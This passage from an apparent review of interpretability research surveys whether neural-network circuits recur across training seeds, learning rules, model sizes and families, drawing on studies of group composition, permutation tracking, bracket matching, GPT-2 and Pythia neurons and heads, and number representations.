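Jeong and colleagues made a prediction that uses neither the initial weights nor a trained network. For a task on a finite group, they calculate from the multiplication table which part of the embedding space a network should end up using:

1. Calculate the character χ of each irreducible representation from the table.
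2. Use it to build a projector, a matrix that keeps only the part of an embedding that belongs to that representation. For S5 the formula is P = (d/120) Σ χ(g)R(g), where d is the representation's dimension, the sum runs over all 120 permutations g, and R(g) is the 120 × 120 matrix that moves the entry for each x to the entry for gx.
3. Keep only those sets of representations that together distinguish every member of the group. The sign alone, for instance, does not.
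4. Choose the set that takes up the fewest dimensions, counting d² for each representation.

They call the result the right subspace, and they proved by symmetry that it must be a combination of whole representations. Multiplying a on the left by one group member and b on the right by another changes the answer in a known way, so it only relabels the task. Only combinations of whole representations stay unchanged under all such relabellings. For S5, the calculation leaves the two tied 16-dimensional candidates.

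#### How often the calculation was right

Jeong and colleagues first confined the embeddings to a correct subspace throughout training. The median step at which the network generalised fell from 64,050 to 150, and the delay vanished for all 20 seeds. Starting with more of the embedding in the subspace also shortened the delay, while a random subspace of the same size had no such effect. The researchers had registered five formulas in advance for how the starting share affects the delay. The best was t₀ + C/αᵖ, where α is now the share of the embedding that starts in the subspace and the other letters are fitted constants. Fitted only to runs that started with extra embedding in the subspace, it predicted that ordinary runs would generalise at step 63,158, an error of 1.4 per cent. The other four formulas were off by at least 29 per cent.

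They then restricted the embeddings to representations that cannot distinguish some members of the group, so the network could not always identify the answer. For example, a network given only the sign of permutations in S5 can tell that the answer is even, but it has 60 even permutations to choose from, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1/60. The researchers calculated such limits for 163 combinations of group, task and restriction. Besides multiplication, the tasks were to predict aba⁻¹, a⁻¹b⁻¹ab and ab²a⁻¹. The networks' final accuracy differed from the limit by 3.0 per cent of the limit on average, and never by more than a fifth of it. In some cases the theory predicted the exact number of correct test pairs. For S5 with only the sign available, it predicted 149 out of 8,640, and all ten seeds got exactly that many right.

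The close match, though impressive, is weak evidence of what an unrestricted network will learn, because the ceilings are mathematical limits on any network that receives the restricted information. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that these tests do not show that the delay is a search.

In 20 ordinary S5 runs, the median share of the embedding in the winning candidate subspace was 90.5 per cent at the end of training. The networks generalised earlier, at a median share of 54.5 per cent. Moving the embedding towards the subspace early in a run, at step 5,000, shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2. The calculation therefore correctly narrowed the embedding's main destination to two candidates, although in eight runs much of the embedding stayed outside the winning one.

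The theory does not predict that choice. The initial weights did not explain it either, since the same candidate won whether or not it started with the larger share. Raising the other candidate's initial share could reverse the outcome, but raising it to 15 per cent did so in only three of ten runs. Jeong and colleagues do not know why one candidate is favoured. One possible reason, based on Wu and colleagues' count of arrows, is that the standard representation needs far fewer neurons than its sign-multiplied counterpart. If that is the cause, the preference should weaken in much wider networks.

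The calculation is far less informative for modular addition. Modulo 113, any one of the 56 frequencies is enough to tell the numbers apart, and each takes up two dimensions, so no frequency gives a smaller solution than another. The smallest solution would also have only one frequency, but every network in the survey learned at least three.

The theory also appears to conflict with margin maximisation. For S5, one theory predicts that networks learn all six non-trivial representations and the other predicts a single four-dimensional one, and each team found roughly what it expected in the networks it trained. Those networks differed in their neurons, penalties and training data, and in whether they had an embedding. Each prediction therefore holds for a type of network, and the multiplication table alone does not determine which representations a network learns.

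The method also needs the group structure to be visible at the input. When Jeong and colleagues placed an ordinary encoder in front of the network, the calculated subspace was no more useful than a random one of the same size.

### The learning rule

Most studies of these circuits used similar training methods, so they could not show how the method affects the solution a network learns. Sager and colleagues varied the learning rule, which combines a procedure that calculates a signal for each weight with an optimiser that turns the signal into a change in the weight. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31.

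Their main measure is the effective number of neurons, (Σa)²/Σa², where each a is how strongly one neuron connects to the next layer. Strengths of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 4/2 = 2. Ordinary training with the optimiser Adam produced about 154 effective neurons in the first hidden layer. When they rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron received one of equal size, the number rose to 254 and accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

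The cause appears to be a balance between learning and weight decay. A neuron with a weak learning signal cannot offset the decay, so its weights shrink until it hardly contributes. Two controls support this explanation. Rescaling only the decay for each neuron spread the circuit just as widely, whereas rescaling the signal and the decay together left it concentrated. Switching to equal signals also reorganised a network that was already trained. Its effective size rose from 60 to over 95 per cent of the layer within 300 epochs, and its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed above 98 per cent.

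#### Seeds compared with learning rules

Under a fixed learning rule, the circuit's effective size had a standard deviation across seeds of about 2 per cent of the layer, whereas changing the rule could move it by almost 40 percentage points. But changing the rule altered the outputs only about as much as changing the seed did. The logits of two ordinarily trained networks with different seeds had a correlation of 0.446, and correlations between networks trained under different rules ranged from 0.427 to 0.467.

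Sager and colleagues conclude that the rule selects the size of the circuit but not its algorithm. Explained variance alone cannot establish this, because they found an overlap of 0.81 between the Clock and Pizza formulas. They rely partly on distance irrelevance, which was 0.976 to 0.990 in the main comparison, far above the range for a Pizza, but the side-by-side inputs of their networks make high values likely anyway. The Clock formula explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the logits after ordinary training and 42 per cent after training with equal signals. On its own, the formula classified every unseen pair correctly, but Swaroop's square waves show that a description can pass such a test without being accurate. The evidence against a plain Pizza is stronger than the evidence that all the networks work identically.

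Circuit size matters when comparing explanations. When the researchers removed the weakest neurons first, the ordinary network could lose 62 per cent of its neurons before accuracy fell below 90 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the network trained with equal signals. A catalogue of smallest working circuits would therefore describe the two networks very differently. Training fifty more seeds under the same rule would not reveal how much of a circuit's size comes from the optimiser.

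### Studying training instead of finished networks

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI has to explain how training produces behaviour. They point out that most circuit studies examine one model, often at only one moment in its training. Such a study can describe what the model computes but not why the computation developed. An account of the training process would apply to every model the process produces. They propose to measure progress by three increasingly demanding abilities: predicting a property before training ends, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing training to reliably produce the desired property.

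The work on groups provides small examples of each. Jeong and colleagues predicted a destination and shortened the delay by intervening in a run, and Sager and colleagues designed a rule that spreads a circuit over nearly all the neurons. But Biderman and colleagues argue that prediction alone is not understanding, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without revealing a cause. For example, the formula for the grokking delay was accurate to 1.4 per cent, but Jeong and colleagues have not established the mechanism behind it, and its exponent changed from 3.2 to 4.4 in another set of seeds.

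Knowing what causes networks to learn a solution can reveal solutions that a survey of trained networks misses. Fifty S5 runs showed no sign of the six-dimensional representation, and more runs of the same kind might never have produced it. Margin maximisation was used to identify conditions under which it should appear, and one network trained under those conditions learned it.

The theories still depend on surveys of many trained networks for much of their support. Jeong and colleagues found the preference for one of the two S5 candidates only because they trained 20 networks; nobody had derived it from theory. The link between a frequency's initial strength and its survival is probabilistic, so a single run could neither establish nor refute it. Biderman and colleagues similarly argue that without systematic studies of variation across seeds, researchers cannot tell a fundamental phenomenon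 from an implementation detail.

A good theory changes which networks are worth training. Without one, researchers have to sample widely and hope to catch rare circuits. With one, they can choose the runs most likely to prove it wrong. For example, if the number of neurons is supposed to explain the preference for the standard representation, they can train very wide S5 networks. A single run can refute a theory that predicts the same result every time, but it takes many runs to test a theory that predicts probabilities. Even a well-supported prediction only suggests what to look for when explaining a particular network.

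## Other simple tasks, and whether hidden differences change behaviour (2023–2026)

There are only 14,400 pairs of permutations in S5, so a network can be tested on all of them. If it composes every pair correctly, whether it uses cosets or matrices affects how we explain it but not its answers. In most other tasks, users can supply inputs that are longer or stranger than anything in the training data. Studies of permutation sequences, brackets and English questions show that networks with near-perfect scores on familiar data can give opposite answers on such inputs, sometimes when only the seed differs. They also show that large differences inside networks may have no effect on the answers, which makes it hard to know which differences to look for.

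### Tracking a sequence of permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, extended group composition from two permutations to a hundred. Their language models read a sequence of permutations of three or five objects and predicted the order of the objects after each permutation. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, some pretrained on ordinary text and others starting from random weights.

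The obvious method is to update the order after every permutation, but in a transformer this takes one layer per step, and a model with 12 layers would soon run out. The researchers found no sign of it. The models consistently learned one of two other mechanisms, which a short example can illustrate. Start with the letters XYZ and apply four permutations:

1. Swap the first two places.
2. Swap the last two places.
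3. Move the first letter to the end.
4. Swap the first two places.

Step by step, this gives YXZ, YZX, ZXY and finally XZY.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations before applying any of them to the letters. Permutations 1 and 2 together move the first letter to the end, and permutations 3 and 4 together swap the first and last places. Combining these gives a single permutation that swaps the last two places, turning XYZ into XZY. Each round doubles the number of permutations covered, so seven rounds are enough for a hundred permutations.

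The parity-associative algorithm first counts the odd permutations. Here three permutations (1, 2 and 4) are odd, so the result is odd too, which leaves only XZY, YXZ and ZYX. The count does not depend on the order of the permutations, so the early layers can do it for the whole sequence at once. The model then works out the missing information in rounds, as before. This might be which letter comes last, which is Y in the example, so only XZY fits. However, the last letters of two halves do not determine the last letter of the whole, so the model has to bring in further information at each round. That may be why this mechanism seemed hard for the models to carry out reliably.

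Li, Guo and Andreas used two tests to tell the mechanisms apart. In the first, they changed the first permutation in a sequence and then restored activations from the original run, layer by layer and for more and more positions. In the second, they trained simple classifiers to read the parity and the full order from each layer. The two tests always agreed on a model's type. The classifiers could read the parity from early layers in parity-associative models, but only at the end or not at all in associative models. Some early attention heads in the parity-associative models also favoured odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest such head did so at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the closest match in an associative model. The researchers caution that these signs are necessary for each mechanism but do not prove that a model uses it.

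Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different mechanisms. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-associative one otherwise. Their size had little effect. Models with the same mechanism still differed in detail. With three objects, the parity-associative models grouped the six possible orders into three pairs, but the pairs varied from model to model.

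Both types of model were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and they began to get the parity and the full order wrong at the same length. The parity-associative models began to get the order wrong first and still got the parity right on some longer sequences. The two mechanisms therefore lead to different kinds of errors as well as different numbers of them.

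In a further experiment, researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, and all five mastered the first 25 permutations. The two associative models could then extend what they had learned to 50, but the three parity-associative models could not. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, in these later experiments, the researchers sorted models by how their accuracy fell with length, not by their internal workings.

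### Brackets and freedom in attention

In a balanced sequence of brackets, every opening bracket has a matching closing one and the pairs do not cross, so [()] is balanced and ([)] is not. A programmer would predict the next closing bracket by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and closing the most recent one. An attention head could do the same by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had seen attention patterns like this in trained transformers. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues proved that very different patterns work just as well.

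Suppose the first layer has labelled each bracket with its type and its depth of nesting. In the second layer, an opening bracket can add a vector for its type and depth, and its partner can subtract the same vector. For the sequence [()([] the total develops as follows:

| Bracket | Contribution | Still in the total |
|---|---|---|
| [ | + square, depth 1 | square 1 |
| ( | + round, depth 2 | square 1, round 2 |
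| ) | − round, depth 2 | square 1 |
| ( | + round, depth 2 | square 1, round 2 |
| [ | + square, depth 3 | square 1, round 2, square 3 |
| ] | − square, depth 3 | square 1, round 2 |

The deepest remaining vector is for a round bracket, so the next closing bracket must be round. This works if the layer attends equally to everything, and that attention pattern shows no trace of a stack. Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, which reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

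Their proof identifies what all perfect solutions of this kind have in common:

1. Take any unfinished sequence and insert the same matched pair many times. The correct next closing bracket does not change.
2. If the pair's two contributions do not cancel, their sum grows with every copy. The network then rescales the total to a fixed length, so the copies eventually drown out everything else.
3. The prediction now depends only on the inserted pair and the last bracket, not on the unmatched bracket that determines the answer. The network must therefore fail on some long sequence.

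A network that is right at every length must therefore make matched pairs cancel. This requires the ratio between the attention paid to the two brackets in a pair to be the same from every later closing bracket inside another pair, but the attention can otherwise vary freely. Wen and colleagues showed that this condition is also sufficient for a suitably built network.

Ordinary training produces networks with different attention patterns. The researchers trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starts on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All of them reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of the attention patterns did not resemble a stack. On one sequence of 16 brackets, the sum of squared differences between two networks' second-layer patterns averaged 2.20, or 2.27 in networks that received no information about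 position, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when the first layer could pass on only type and depth, so most of the variation depended on what information the first layer could pass on.

The networks did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Among those with the restricted first layer, networks that were further from making matched pairs cancel tended to be less accurate. An extra penalty on networks whose output changed when matched brackets were put in front of a sequence brought them closer to cancellation and made them more accurate. But on sequences that break off before every bracket is closed, the correlation disappeared, though the penalty still helped. So although every perfect network must make matched pairs cancel, how close imperfect networks come to doing this is a poor guide to which will do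 better.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Brackets also provide the clearest test of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Biderman and colleagues, in arguing that researchers should study variation between training runs, cite an experiment with hundreds of small models as evidence that different mechanisms lead to different behaviour in unusual cases. In that experiment, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to accept or reject sequences with one type of bracket. Every training example fitted two rules equally well:

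- Counting: accept if there are as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nesting: accept if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before its partner.

The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 sequences like)(, which have equal counts but are not properly nested. A network that counts accepts all of them, and one that checks nesting rejects them all. The networks had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer and one of three levels of weight decay. For each combination of settings there were 15 runs with different initial weights or data orders. All 270 networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar sequences, but they disagreed widely on the unfamiliar ones:

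| Layers | Networks | Accepted all | Went by the first bracket | Rejected at least 90% | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Only three networks rejected every sequence. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, could change a network's rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points. So two networks with the same settings and almost the same test score can behave in nearly opposite ways on unusual inputs.

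The 18 one-layer networks that went by the first bracket accepted a sequence if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that nobody had built into the data. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar sequences, because it wrongly accepts half of the unbalanced ones. Ordinary testing would not have revealed it. The researchers think the rule is left over from early training, since many one-layer networks passed through a similar phase. All 18 had trained without weight decay, which removes parts that no longer help.

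Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that networks follow one rule or another and do not fall on a continuum. Their plots do show clusters, but about 130 of the 180 networks with two or three layers rejected between 10 and 90 per cent of the unfamiliar sequences, so many networks seem to follow a rule only approximately.

### Predicting behaviour from the inside

In the same study, the researchers tested whether a network's attention on familiar sequences predicted its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They looked for attention heads that separate positions where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Of the networks with two or three layers that had such a head, 96 per cent rejected most of the unfamiliar sequences. However, only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected most of these sequences had such a head.

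A fairer test is to make predictions for networks that played no part in building the predictor. The next table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other network, so 0.5 is chance:

| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
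| Layers, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, they predicted more than the network's internals did. Examining the internals helped when the combination of layers and weight decay was new. The general statistics did slightly better than the head that the researchers could interpret, so prediction did not require understanding the mechanism.

A head could also predict a behaviour without causing it. The researchers made the attention uniform in every head and tested the networks again. Networks with one kind of nesting head then rejected fewer of the unfamiliar sequences, as expected. But networks with a more common kind rejected more of them, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the networks would follow it. On familiar sequences, the same ablation lowered accuracy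 by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on the two kinds of data had a correlation of 0.24. This is a problem for the usual test of a circuit, because a part that seems unnecessary on the training distribution may still matter on other data.

The team repeated the study with 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in random seed. In every training example, the first auxiliary verb was also the main clause's auxiliary, so a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first one produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences. The published figures imply that about 53 of them mostly moved the main auxiliary on unfamiliar ones and about 26 did not.

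Of the models with an early head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76 per cent generalised in this way. That is only modestly higher than the 67 per cent for all the models, although the rate for models without such a head works out at about 40 per cent. Ablating these heads had almost no effect.

Researchers can also use predictions to determine what a mechanism does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model whose choice of gender might depend on a person's profession or on gender directly. Repeating the analysis supports both explanations, but they make different predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and only testing those predictions can show which is correct.

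For many tasks, researchers know that behaviour varies without knowing what differs inside the networks. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports ten runs on adding 100-digit numbers. Near-perfect accuracy was possible, but results varied greatly between seeds. A comparison of 15 models, from three sets of initial weights and five data orders, suggested that both sources of randomness contribute to the variation.

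### Closed and open lists of solutions

The case for a catalogue of circuits assumed that researchers can list a task's possible mechanisms in advance. For group composition, they can derive the building blocks from representation theory before training a network. Tracking a sequence of permutations uses the same groups, but the theory does not cover how to combine a hundred steps. Li, Guo and Andreas considered three candidate algorithms from earlier work. Two of them never appeared, and many models learned a parity-associative algorithm that the researchers had not seen proposed before.

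Algebra can describe many other tasks, but this does not give a list of their solutions. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) represents tracking tasks as monoids, which resemble groups except that steps need not be reversible. Overwriting a stored value, for example, destroys the old one. Bracket sequences with limited nesting fit this description, because two types of bracket and four levels allow only 31 stacks. The hierarchy orders tasks by difficulty and relates them to the architectures that can solve them. But representations of monoids, unlike those of groups, do not always split completely into irreducible parts, so there is no equally simple list of components to look for. For brackets, Wen and colleagues' theorem gives a condition that one kind of solution must meet, and a continuous range of attention patterns meets it.

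Even so, a single explanation can sometimes apply to many networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They used an explanation of the weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy, as the later proofs did for permutation networks. They devised 102 proof strategies and checked that their proofs carried over to 151 seeds and four list lengths. The networks therefore had enough in common for the same arguments to apply, though they may have differed in ways the proofs did not use.

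Recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their activity forward, show that a list of solutions can look complete when it is not. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained to produce rhythms also developed several internal structures for one task, though some features recurred in most runs.

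*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) searched for solutions that ordinary training misses. It trained each new network with a penalty on any activity that a linear formula could predict from earlier networks. The resulting networks kept information in constantly changing activity, whereas the usual solutions hold it in stable or slowly changing states. Some did better under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. A catalogue built from ordinary training runs could miss these solutions, however many runs it included.

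For tasks like these, a catalogue can record which mechanisms researchers have found and how each tends to fail, but it cannot rule out others. Someone worried about unusual inputs can also write down several rules that fit the training data, construct inputs on which the rules disagree, and test the network on those. This doesn't require explaining the network's weights, but it covers only the rules that someone has thought of. Researchers found the 18 networks that relied on the first bracket because the test set happened to include sequences beginning with each kind of bracket.

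## The same question in language models (2022–2026)

In 2022, the induction head was the best evidence that an explanation of one language model would hold for others. Researchers have since compared models that differ only in seed, models of different sizes or at different stages of training, and models from different families. The models often resemble one another in what their parts do and when these parts form, but much less in which parts perform a given function.

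### Models that differ only in seed

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that recur across networks trained from different random seeds. They used five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Like Li and colleagues in 2015, they searched for each neuron's most closely correlated counterpart in the other networks. They measured the correlations across 100 million tokens (words and word fragments). Because the best of tens of thousands of candidates will correlate to some extent by chance, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which gave them a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

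In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, an open model built for research. Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. But GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, so size can hardly explain their difference.

Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some respond to one particular word, to a position in the text or to negation, and 18 of the 26 letters each have their own neuron. All five versions of GPT-2 medium also shared a broader pattern. Neurons that raise the logits of a set of related tokens, such as years, become common after the halfway point, and neurons that lower such logits become more common at the very end. Different neurons can therefore fill similar roles. Gurnee and colleagues took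 the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are usually the wrong unit of analysis.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 per cent at one quarter of training to 5.7 per cent at three quarters, and over 80 per cent of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share depends heavily on the threshold, since 11.3 per cent of neurons would pass at 0.4 and only 2.4 per cent at 0.6. Ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while ablating the non-universal ones reportedly changed little. If the second ablation really removed all the non-universal neurons, as the main text says, GPT-2 small could do without about 94 per cent of its neurons. That is hard to believe, so the reported difference needs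 an independent check.

The largest comparison of seeds concerns attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 models, with 50 seeds for each of 24 small architectures and five seeds for each of two versions of GPT-2 small. They matched each head with the one in the same layer of another model that had the most similar attention patterns over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable in the deeper models. Heads in early and late layers also resemble their neighbours within the same model, which makes a close match easier to find, so the high scores in those layers are weaker evidence of stability.

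Some of the variation comes from the training method. When Bali and colleagues switched to an optimiser with weight decay, the heads of deeper models became more similar across seeds, and the models predicted text about as well as before. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads, but the researchers used a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. They also report that unstable heads matter more in later layers, but the correlations behind this are small and noisy.

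When a component forms during training can vary less across models than where it forms in the network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve for all the models explained 95 per cent of the variance in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied considerably more. Trott notes that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head contributes to the model.

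### Training stage and model size

The same contrast between roles and parts appears when researchers follow one model through training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. It used four tasks: identifying an indirect object, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, making a verb agree with its subject and completing a range of years with a later year. For each model and checkpoint, the researchers used an automated method to score every connection between components, then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

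Important attention heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The main head for finding the next item in a sequence stopped doing so near the end of training, just as another head started. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

To see whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M by hand. The circuit followed the steps Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, and copy suppression heads also lowered the score of the repeated name at the end.

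They then disrupted each step at many checkpoints and measured the damage as a share of the damage from disrupting everything that could feed into the same point. These shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads in the last step. The shares stayed fairly constant after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles.

The shares were also high in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits differed in some ways. For example, the 160M circuit lacked a type of duplicate-detecting head that was present in others. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. This was the best evidence in 2024 that an algorithm can stay the same when its components change. However, it covers one algorithm in one model family, and a share of just over 50 per cent means other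 mechanisms could also be involved. Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of solutions.

### Models from different families

Two small models of similar size seem to compare numbers differently. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should prefer endings above 32. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 small uses mainly two attention heads for this, whereas Pythia-160M uses five heads and a component in the hidden layers that also supports subject-verb agreement. Within the Pythia family, by contrast, Tigges and colleagues found that heads relevant to the task formed at similar points in training across model sizes.

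This suggests that a model's family matters more than its size, but the two results use different methods and measure different things. Earlier studies had also examined hidden neurons involved in comparing years, so the narrow circuit in GPT-2 may partly reflect how *Beyond Patching* searched for it. Even the indirect-object circuit differs between the families. Copy suppression heads help Pythia choose the right name but work against that choice in the original GPT-2 circuit.

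Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The next table gives the number of heads that he had to ablate, roughly in order of importance, to cause 80 per cent of the possible damage:

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated pattern | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
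| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper gives both figures for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model.) On every task, model family predicts how concentrated the circuit is better than model size does. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped attention in Qwen2.5, where several heads share some of their weights. But removing one shared part can disable six or seven heads at once, so the counts are not quite comparable. The families also differ in training data and other ways, and he acknowledges that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without grouped attention.

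It is also unclear whether the single head in Qwen2.5 contains the whole circuit. In the two larger models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first attention layer. A head there might prepare the input for many tasks, and ablating it would then ruin performance even if the rest of the computation happened elsewhere. Ablating a random middle-layer head did no damage, but this does not rule out such a general role.

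#### The same waves with different uses

Representations of numbers seem much more uniform. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models from different families represent numbers with the same dominant frequencies, similar to the circles found in modular addition. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined. The same waves appeared in older word embeddings and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so the waves alone cannot show that a model does arithmetic.

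Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They proved that a wave of the right period is necessary for this but not sufficient. A small example based on their construction places six numbers on a line in two ways:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
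| Second arrangement | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

In both arrangements, each odd number lies exactly 1 above the even number before it, so the wave of period 2 is equally strong. In the first, a cut at 0.5 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. In the second, 4 lies between 1 and 3, so no single cut can separate them.

Trained models show the same difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for remainders modulo 10 in a transformer with 300 million parameters. It scored at chance in an LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same data, even though the LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number normally appears, the transformer kept its waves but the classifier's score fell to chance. All these models would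 have looked alike in a comparison of their waves' frequencies. The criticism matters less for the modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, because their ablations showed that it used its waves.

#### Regularities across models

Comparing many models can also reveal a regularity without finding the same circuit in each. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) examined 13 models that typically answered 87 per cent of sums correctly when they were written in digits but only 36 per cent when they were written in English words. Models whose circuits for the two formats overlapped more were better at sums in English words, with a correlation of 0.75. The relationship was weaker in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 13 models, but finding them required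 comparing more than one model.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in three models with about a billion parameters each, and suggests looking for regularities within classes of architecture. If such differences persist at 70 billion parameters and above, each frontier model would need its own analysis.

### Why a survey of language models is harder

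Representation theory provides a list of candidate mechanisms for finite groups, but nobody has such a list for identifying indirect objects or recalling facts. Automated methods identify which components matter but not what they compute. Tigges and colleagues could test for an algorithm only because Wang and colleagues had already described it in GPT-2 small.

Even one model may use different mechanisms for what researchers call a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided four tasks into 32 variants, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences. Circuits for one variant often failed on another variant of the same task, though not in arithmetic or in continuing sequences. Two models could therefore appear to have different mechanisms because researchers tested them on different sentences.

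Training a language model also costs far more than training an S5 network, and analyzing it adds to the cost. Tigges and colleagues left out the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters when searching for circuits. Bali and colleagues chose their model sizes partly to fit their budget.

Most researchers therefore depend on the few published sets of models that differ only in seed:

- *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, which gives ten seeds at each of five sizes. The largest has 410 million parameters.
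- GPT-2 small and medium have five seeds each. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out one of the medium models because of a known fault.
- *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also draws on two other families, DataDecide and Delphi.

Even ten seeds would have a 60 per cent chance of missing a circuit that appears in 5 per cent of training runs.

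Training more seeds would not settle which models to compare. Researchers surveying S5 networks can sample at random from runs with fixed settings, but a claim about "language models" covers models with different architectures, datasets and developers. Trott points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be.

### From a small model to a larger one

Interpreting a small model has helped predict the mechanism of a larger model in the same family in at least one case, the indirect-object circuit in Pythia. The steps found at 160 million parameters also accounted for much of the behaviour at 2.8 billion, although the explanation did not specify which heads would carry them out. There is much less evidence for larger gaps in size.

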